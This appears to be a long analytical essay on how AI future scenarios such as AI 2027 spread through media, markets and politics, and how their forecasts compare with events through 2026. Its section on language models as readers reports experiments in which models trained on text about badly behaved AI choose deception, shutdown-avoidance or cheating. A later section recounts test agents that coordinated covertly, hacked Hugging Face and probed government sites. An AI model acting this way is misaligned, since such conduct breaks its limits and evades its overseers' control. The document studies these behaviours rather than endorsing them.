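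The study has several weaknesses as evidence about AI. The students were taking a course in environmental psychology, which helps explain why they wrote so much about pollution, and only 13 of their 88 undesirable futures were in the category for robots and intelligent machines. They always wrote the bad future first, so they may have been tired when they wrote the good one, or simply reversed what they had just written. The researchers also assumed a lot when they coded the stories. For example, they classed a story about a lake poisoned by factories under *WALL-E*, although its author could have got the idea from the news.

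### What changes people's beliefs about AI

No published experiment appears to have given ordinary readers a complete AI scenario and measured their beliefs before and after. Several studies have tested something smaller or slightly different.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

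The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. The effect depended strongly on what they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
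| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for experts comes from only two people who changed their answers. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the increase could reflect a wish to please the speaker or an hour spent thinking about the subject. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Even so, the pattern among newcomers is plausible, and newcomers are the most likely to form their first impression of AI risk from a scenario. But the event was mainly an argument and a discussion, so the results don't isolate the effect of the book's story.

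An early date alone doesn't seem to frighten people. UC Merced describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which Americans read a short text about AI that could replace workers in many professions. The text gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, chosen at random for each reader. People who read that such AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far away. If the same is true of longer texts, a scenario set in 2027 affects readers mostly for reasons other than its date.

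The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment that tested a story about rivalry. About half of the 42 volunteers imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. All of them then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Estimates tended to be higher among those who had imagined the scenario, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about race talk might lead one to expect lower ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 20 people, and all the volunteers came from one online community. The experiment also measured how likely people thought cooperation was, not how willing they were to cooperate.

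Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, to test the complaint that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms (such as bias), or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

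This is good evidence against the idea that one fear replaces the other in readers' minds. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited. A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for biased hiring software, even if its members worry equally about both. The experiments also measured responses to headlines soon after people read them, whereas someone may think about a long story for months.

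In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned each AI expert one of four readings, including an extract from *Situational Awareness* and, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. This design would suit a proper test of scenarios, but only about 28 experts read each text, so a convincing test would need many more people. Some could read all of *AI 2027*, some an equally detailed story about an ordinary future, and others the arguments from *AI 2027* without the story. A second survey a few months later would show whether any change lasted.

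### What people click on and share

A story can affect readers only if they find it, and most people see the headline first. The news site Upworthy used to show randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article and count the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Claire Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 headline versions and 5.7 million clicks from these tests. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1%.

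The 2.3% is a relative increase. Visitors clicked about 15 times per 1,000 headline views, so one more negative word added about one click per 3,000 views. To get four times as many clicks from this effect alone, a headline would need about 61 more negative words than its rival. A small advantage can grow if websites promote whatever gets clicked first, but negative wording alone can't explain a large skew.

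Headline words associated with sadness increased clicks, but words associated with fear reduced them. This weakens the assumption that frightening AI stories are bound to spread. The tests compared different headlines for the same article, so they can't show whether people prefer articles about disasters to articles about ordinary life.

People may share different things from those they click on. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman (2012) studied which of almost 7,000 *New York Times* articles readers emailed most. Overall, readers emailed positive articles more than negative ones. They also emailed articles that inspired awe, anger or anxiety more often, and sad ones less often. Much of this evidence is observational, but Berger and Milkman also ran experiments in which more exciting or infuriating versions of a story made people more willing to pass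 it on.

These results fit a preference for strong feelings better than a preference for bad news. A cure for every disease could inspire awe, and a robot uprising could cause anxiety. A future in which hospitals slowly change their procedures would probably do neither, even if it saved many lives.

### Language models as readers

AI systems also learn from stories about AI. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which is called pretraining. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, in later stages called post-training. If the AI systems in those documents mostly deceive people and seize power, the model might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI and then behave that way itself.

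Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary text, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

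The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans its successor. There were two sets of questions, and the artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
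|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect, which disappeared on the second set. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 51% could also partly reflect confusion. The good examples had a much larger effect, and it carried over to new situations.

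Post-training changed the results again. When the researchers instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct, but they also report that some other ways of adding the bad examples left models worse even after post-training.

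In an earlier experiment, published in January 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents claiming that Claude, the company's AI, often cheats to get high scores. The documents contained no examples of how to cheat, but the model became more inclined to cheat. Further training removed the most serious cheating.

Neither experiment tested the effect of a few famous scenarios in a normal collection of text. Tice and colleagues added a total of about 11 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of artificial documents, many of them written to match particular test questions, whereas *AI 2027* is one document, even if thousands of people discuss it. Removing discussion of AI took out much more than frightening stories, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing those stories alone. Their models were far weaker than the leading systems and answered multiple-choice questions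 instead of carrying out tasks. The cost of training also kept them from repeating each run to measure how much the results varied by chance.

Authors who worry about this effect can still write about dangerous situations. In many of the documents about well-behaved AI, the system considers a harmful action and decides against it.

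## How AI scenarios reach the press, politicians and investors

Most people who hear about an AI scenario probably never open it. They hear about it from a news report, a video or a friend, and each retelling leaves out part of the story. *AI 2027* is the easiest scenario to follow from one retelling to the next, because its authors and promoters published figures as they went along.

| Date | Event | Known audience |
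|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | Publication | Almost a million website visitors within weeks |
| April 2025 | Interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel | 166,000 views within weeks |
| 15 May 2025 | Interview in the *New York Times* | Unknown |
| 21 May 2025 | Vice President JD Vance mentions reading it | Unknown |
| 9 July 2025 | Video by the careers charity 80,000 Hours | 8.9 million views by December, over 10 million by March 2026 |
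| January 2026 | Newspapers report that its authors have delayed doomsday | Unknown |
| 22 January 2026 | A member of the House of Lords cites it | Unknown |

The launch of *AI 2027* relied on reputation as well as the story. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten began with Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts and joked that "He got it all right", before admitting several misses. In a post about reactions to the scenario, the team listed appearances on shows as different as the *New York Times*'s *Hard Fork* and the conservative host Glenn Beck's programme, as well as talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

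The audience figures grew in the retelling. The team had reported almost a million visitors to its website. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, says that over a million people "read it" in the first few weeks. The number of visitors may well have passed a million by then, but many people who open a very long web page leave after a paragraph.

### A vice president and a video

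In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo's forecast by asking when Skynet, from *Terminator*, would be "fully operational". Six days later, Douthat published *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an hour-long interview in Rome that covered AI among many other topics. Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and said he was worried.

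Douthat also asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In *AI 2027*, the characters who make that argument win the vote in the ending where everyone dies. Evidently, a reader can take the scenario's warning seriously and still be persuaded by the reasoning it warns against. Vance's remarks show that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it influenced any decision there.

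The largest audience came from the 80,000 Hours video *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025). It presents *AI 2027* as a "month by month prediction" by a man known for being right early, and plays the clip of Vance. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watching, an average of nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of the video. Many viewers must have left long before the end, so they may know about the race but not its two possible endings. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports that views had passed 10 million by the following March.

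The scenario came up briefly in Parliament. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a peer asking how the British government was preparing for "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". The minister described the AI Security Institute's work and didn't mention the scenario. A later speaker asked when the government would legislate on superintelligence, and again got a general answer about regulation.

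### A version without China

Coverage in China left out different parts of the story. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine articles, videos and discussions, most of them from the first four days after publication. One article, which appeared on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper, included a timeline of the scenario that omitted every reference to China. Several other writers also left out DeepCent, the espionage and the race between the United States and China, and concentrated on the technology. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials, editors or cautious writers made these cuts. Self-censorship is a likely explanation, because the original website remained accessible in China.

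Some writers seem to have copied from each other, since they described the 71-page report as 76 pages long. A video maker covered only the slowdown ending and told viewers to look up the other, while a blogger covered the race ending and left out the slowdown. The study rates a short post, which had 24 views two weeks after publication, as the most faithful. The post labelled the scenario science fiction, which may have made it safer to discuss espionage and Taiwan.

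Most of the other items also had small audiences, but a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had 155,480 views, nearly as many as Patel's interview had in its first weeks. Many people there complained that the scenario was biased against China, so they had clearly seen a version that included China. The edited articles left out the US–China contest, one of the features that make well-known scenarios look alike, because of political caution. Circulation therefore doesn't always add drama, and selection in one country can counteract selection in another.

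### How a forecast became a postponement

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which put automated coding several years later than the project had previously forecast. The *Guardian* reported this under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", referring to Kokotajlo. The model estimated when AI would reach various levels of ability, not when humanity would end.

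Other outlets went further. The technology site eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine *Inc.*, states that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI has only just automated coding by then, and humans go extinct in mid-2030, in one of the two endings. TechCentral.ie put the extinction in "the mid-2030s", about five years later than the scenario does.

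The authors replied on 27 January in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They sorted the errors by outlet and found two main problems in the *Guardian*'s arithmetic, both of which it shared with the *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*:

- The reports compared the old forecast's most likely year with a result from the new model that used median settings. This exaggerated the change, since the most likely year was earlier than the median.
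- They treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view. It came from Lifland's settings, and Lifland expects slower progress.

A fair comparison uses the same person and the same measure. The table shows each man's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
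|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years later |

*Inc.* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his estimate from 2027 to 2034. The magazine was right that he had become less sure of an early date. *The Independent* accurately quoted him as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with much uncertainty. He had written that in November, two months before the coverage.

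The group shares some of the blame with the journalists. It concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely dates prominently, and it changed the website's default settings after the articles appeared. Putting 2027 in the scenario's title also makes readers more likely to treat that year as the prediction. Still, the reporters' errors mostly had the same effect. They turned a range of dates into a single date, and a programming milestone into the end of the world, which made the later revision look like a retreat.

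The correction probably reached far fewer people than the mistakes did. It got 65 likes on the AI Futures Project's blog, while the April 2026 update that moved the forecasts earlier again got 165.

### A story and a fall in share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* as a free blog post, written as a look back from 2028. In its scenario, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2%, consumers have stopped spending, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its peak. The post reportedly drew more than 22 million views on the social network X.

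On Monday the real S&P 500 fell by more than 1%, and several companies named in the post lost between 4% and 8%, according to the CHRO Association, an organisation for heads of personnel, which says that the post "helped sink" the index. A headline that day, on Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), already presented the post's thought experiment as a forecast that the index was "to drop 38%" by June 2028.

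Commentators disagreed about how much of the fall the post explained:

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| DePorre, 23 February | The post was the "primary reason" |
| TheStreet | News coverage blamed tariffs for most of the day, but fear of AI did more damage |
| FXStreet, 24 February | The post was "suddenly cited as the catalyst", which may be too simple |
| Bloomberg, 25 February | The post may have "partly caused" the dip |
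| Greenberg | The market was so fragile that any headline could have moved it |

DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, also noted that Citrini had clearly said it was not making a prediction, and that investors were already nervous. TheStreet published both his article and the more mixed account. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) questioned whether the fall was about AI at all. The cautious wording in Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) fits the evidence best, though Greenberg's explanation is compatible with it, since a trigger has more effect when investors are already nervous.

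The timing alone is weak evidence that the post caused the fall. The S&P 500 falls by more than 1% on roughly one trading day in ten, so a fall on the Monday after a gloomy weekend post could easily be a coincidence. The larger falls among the companies named in the post are better evidence, because a dispute about tariffs gives investors no obvious reason to sell shares in those companies in particular. But Citrini presumably named them because they looked vulnerable to AI, and other investors could have noticed the same weakness without reading the post.

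Economists usually approach this problem with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from what happened:

unexplained change = actual change − β × change in the market

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. If a share with a β of 1.3 fell by 6% while the market fell by 1%, the unexplained change would be −6 + 1.3 = −4.7 percentage points. A researcher would then compare the companies named in the post with similar ones it left out, and check whether a gap opened between the two groups as the post spread. If both groups fell equally, a general fear of AI would be the better explanation. None of these commentators reports such a test, so the claim that a story moved the market is plausible but unproven.

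The founder of Citrini seems to have believed that its AI post affected the market. He said he would never have released it for free if he had known that it could (GMT8 Press, 2026, *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction*). By Thursday, the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal accusing Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

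Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the reaction with that to the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which he says sent thousands of Americans fleeing from their homes. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, and cite a ratings survey in which only about 2% of households were listening to the programme. Reports of an AI scenario's effect may be exaggerated too, since claims that a story had a powerful effect can spread for reasons of their own.

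### A hopeful scenario and an official one

*AI 2040* had many of the same advantages as *AI 2027*. The same group spent most of a year on it and published it on 9 July 2026, by which time its members were much better known. The *Washington Post* covered it, and Frazier, a law lecturer who hosts a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, interviewed Kokotajlo about it.

About a month after publication, the AI Futures Project's post announcing *AI 2040* had 200 likes and 53 comments. The scenario took a year of work, but the announcement had only 35 more likes than the routine update in April. Likes on a blog come mostly from existing subscribers, though, and the group doesn't seem to have released a visitor count, so *AI 2040* may have reached far more people than the likes suggest.

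The press reported even the hopeful scenario alongside the frightening one. The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on the *Post*, introduced *AI 2040* as a proposal for avoiding "doomsday". It also described both endings of *AI 2027* as catastrophes, with extinction in one and a single power ruling the world in the other, although Kokotajlo's team had meant the second to be hopeful.

Early attention may also be the wrong measure of a plan's success. Kokotajlo told the *Post* that an American president would one day panic about AI, and that he hoped ideas like Plan A would be part of public debate by then. If that happens, the plan's success will depend on whether officials can find it during the crisis, which nobody can measure yet.

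The British government's scenarios are even harder to trace, and no comparable visitor or view counts seem to exist for them. The House of Lords exchange on Britain's preparedness for AI allows one small comparison. The Government Office for Science had published a set of scenarios to help with that preparation the year before, but nobody mentioned them in 18 contributions, and the only scenario anyone named was the American one.

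Official scenarios can influence decisions without reaching the public. A workshop might change a department's plans and leave no public record, so counts of views and headlines will understate the reach of planning exercises compared with stories written for the web.

### Fame, money and timing

Drama is only one possible reason these texts were received so differently. Having famous authors also helps. One commenter on Zhihu took *AI 2027* more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. But a post by Citrini, which Bloomberg called "lesser-known", still spread within a day, although Citrini already had a following among investors. Fame also didn't guarantee *AI 2040* the same reach.

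The effect of spending is easier to assess, because 80,000 Hours made two videos with similar budgets. The one about *AI 2027* cost about $160,000, including staff time. The other cost about $174,000 and covered a real event, in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. By December 2025, the Grok video had 2.7 million views, less than a third of the *AI 2027* video's total, although viewers watched a larger share of it.

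The comparison is imperfect because the *AI 2027* video had been out for three months longer and had the novelty of a new channel. Messinger also credits the presenter, the cinematic style and repeated tests of titles and thumbnails, most of which the two videos shared. However, the BBC's video about *AI 2027* was also unusually successful, and another YouTuber's film about it drew eight times her normal audience. The subject itself seems to attract viewers, whoever presents it. Messinger suspects that having a story keeps people watching, which would also help an eventful story about an ordinary future.

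Timing probably mattered most for Citrini's post, which reached investors when they were already selling shares because of AI. Quality could also matter, but it is hard to separate from the other factors. *AI 2027* had months of research behind it, which gave journalists a reason to trust it, while Citrini's post spread with little more than a plausible chain of events and frightened investors. With so few cases, almost any of these explanations can be made to fit.

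### What ordinary AI news looks like

Coverage of these scenarios is a small part of what newspapers print about AI, and several research teams have studied AI coverage more broadly. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined 30 years of *New York Times* articles. They found that optimistic coverage consistently outweighed pessimistic coverage, although worries about losing control of AI had become more common in the years before the study.

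In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho examined AI coverage in five newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Business and technology were the main topics. Journalists discussed benefits more often than risks but tended to describe the risks more specifically, so readers might remember the risks better despite reading about them less often.

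*An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry. Chinese coverage seems to have had a similar slant. *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer) compared articles on the social platform WeChat with the online edition of the state newspaper *People's Daily*, and found mostly positive discussion with a strong interest in economic benefits.

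These studies used different categories, so we can't use them to tell which country's press is most worried. They also cover the years before ChatGPT, and newspapers may well have become gloomier since. They are still evidence against the idea that editors have always preferred disasters, though they don't show that newspapers describe ordinary futures. Most AI news is about the near present. An article about a new voice assistant, for example, covers a product people can buy this year and seldom considers what twenty years of such products would do to schools or hospitals. Dramatic scenarios therefore have little competition when a newspaper does look further ahead.

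### The scenarios that nobody read

Famous scenarios are a biased sample for studying what makes a scenario famous. Suppose five scenarios become famous, and four of them are dramatic. Whether drama helped depends on how many dramatic and undramatic scenarios people wrote.

| Dramatic scenarios written | Ordinary scenarios written | Share of dramatic ones that became famous | Share of ordinary ones that became famous | Effect of drama |
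|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 4/8 = 50% | 1/10 = 10% | Five times likelier to become famous |
| 40 | 10 | 4/40 = 10% | 1/10 = 10% | None |
| 80 | 10 | 4/80 = 5% | 1/10 = 10% | Half as likely to become famous |

All three rows have the same list of famous texts, even though readers prefer drama in the first row and ordinary futures in the last. In the last row, the list is dramatic only because authors write so many dramatic stories.

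Some dramatic but little-known scenarios are easy to find. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* shares its timeline and publisher with *AI 2027*, but had only 87 likes on the publisher's blog. *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a response to *AI 2027* by a reader called Yitzi, describes a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and mass protests that delay the intelligence explosion. Few people outside *AI 2027*'s audience are likely to have heard of it. Many others, including most of the entries in Kokotajlo's contest, must have gone unrecorded because they are on personal blogs with no readers.

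A researcher could estimate the missing numbers by listing every AI scenario that appears on a fixed set of blogs, forums and institutional websites over several months, before anyone knows which will succeed. Following every scenario on the list for a year would show how often each kind spreads. The list would still miss scenarios their authors never finished.

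## How the scenarios compare with events through 2026

Several scenarios made predictions for dates that have now arrived, so readers can check whether the dramatic ones have been more wrong than the less dramatic ones. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* has the longest track record. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

### The 2021 forecast

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and grades each one.

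| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The post adds up the last two columns incorrectly, so its own totals differ slightly. More than half of the predictions were right, which is impressive for a detailed story, though accuracy fell each year. The technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones. The grader spent about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland.

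Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had foreseen that developers would make models work longer before answering, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He had also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political camps, each with its own technology, but concedes that this was probably wrong. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories and wrongly thought developers would train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy.

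The propaganda story, the most dramatic part of the essay, turned out wrong, and so did some less dramatic parts. In the essay, excitement about AI fades in 2024 as growth in chatbot use slows, and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. Kokotajlo puts the real number in the billions.

A good record also involves a selection effect, because people remember a forecaster who was right. *2025 in AI predictions* lists some who were wrong. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in the same year an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

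### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their newer scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. They averaged the results by category and got about 65%.

| | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
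| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They judged most of the scenario's verbal predictions to be on schedule, but some were easy to get right. For example, its description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out.

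A pace can be converted into a date:

real date = publication date + (date in the story − publication date) ÷ pace

The story's takeoff runs from the start of 2027, when AI automates coding in the group's calculation, to the end of that year.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
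| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of one year, which most readers would still call dramatic. This assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff in the 65% case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The project also reported some errors. In the story, China's government merges its AI companies and makes AI chips a top priority by mid-2026, but it didn't seem to have done either. The largest error was about how much the public cares about AI, which hardly changed in one survey.

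Authors who grade their own predictions have many chances to be lenient. The August estimate left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, so part of the improvement may come from the change in method. The group also has to guess how much AI speeds up research, both in the story and in reality. Progress on this measure scored only 17% in February. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the figure was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the story's start.

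There is also evidence that the team graded itself with restraint. In February, a simple average of the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median 84%, but the team preferred a lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was no harsher. It found that in September 2025, six months after the scenario was published, events were about one month behind it, a pace of roughly 83%.

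*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) similarly reviews Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, rating three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. This error weakens the essay's case for guarding an American lead, since a lead is worth less if rivals can download a model that is nearly as good.

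### Forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts four times since late 2025, once towards later dates and three times towards earlier ones.

| Update | Change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Years later | A new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | About a year and a half earlier | Faster progress on coding tasks |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Coding speed-ups and revenue gave similar dates |
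| November 2026 | Much earlier | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the November change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's group calculated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All the forecasters now thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

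The scenario therefore went from being judged somewhat too fast to being judged too slow in three months, mainly because of one estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It published quickly and warned of possible errors. Some of its supporting calculations rely on what AI company staff say about their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

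Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Press coverage has also changed since January, when it reported a delayed doomsday. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) has a headline saying that superintelligence could arrive "as soon as next year".

The authors moved their dates later when they thought the evidence required it, which somewhat weakens the idea that they simply prefer drama. But the revisions also show that any single grade deserves little weight.

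### Break-ins and pauses

Some events of 2026 would have looked far-fetched in a cautious forecast. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their own message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

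Copies of Agent-4 also work together unnoticed in *AI 2027*, but they do so to build a successor that shares their goals. METR concluded that the real agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Pauses followed, as in the story's happier ending. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government sites. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

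The events are dramatic, but so far they have unfolded more gradually than in the story. OpenAI stopped, restarted and stopped again within about six weeks rather than taking one decisive vote, and none of these decisions has visibly settled the long-run outcome. A historian might treat the attack as a turning point or as one accident among many, depending on what happens next.

### Slow change in companies and jobs

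Evidence from the wider economy seems to fit a gradual scenario better. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI, and the share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September, similarly found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

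Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Supporters of either kind of future can cite this result, since *AI 2027* also depicts junior programmers struggling to find work in late 2026 while most people keep their jobs.

AI developers' revenue is a better test of *AI 2027* than adoption is, because the scenario's early takeoff doesn't depend on wide adoption. Reported revenue is ahead of the scenario, which has the leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. But the scenario values the leading company at $2.5 trillion, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4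 trillion.

### Is a cautious forecast more accurate?

A forecast of little change can be as wrong as a forecast of upheaval, even if it sounds more sober. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a specialist admits to a similar mistake. The forecaster had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as METR's measurements suggest when the results are easy to check, but the actual figure seems to be about 20 times.

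Forecasters also commonly overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overshot on benchmarks that year, and that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts. However, forecasters in the same survey expected the leading companies to earn only about half of what they actually earned. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, so a forecaster who overestimated progress in 2025 might have underestimated it in 2026.

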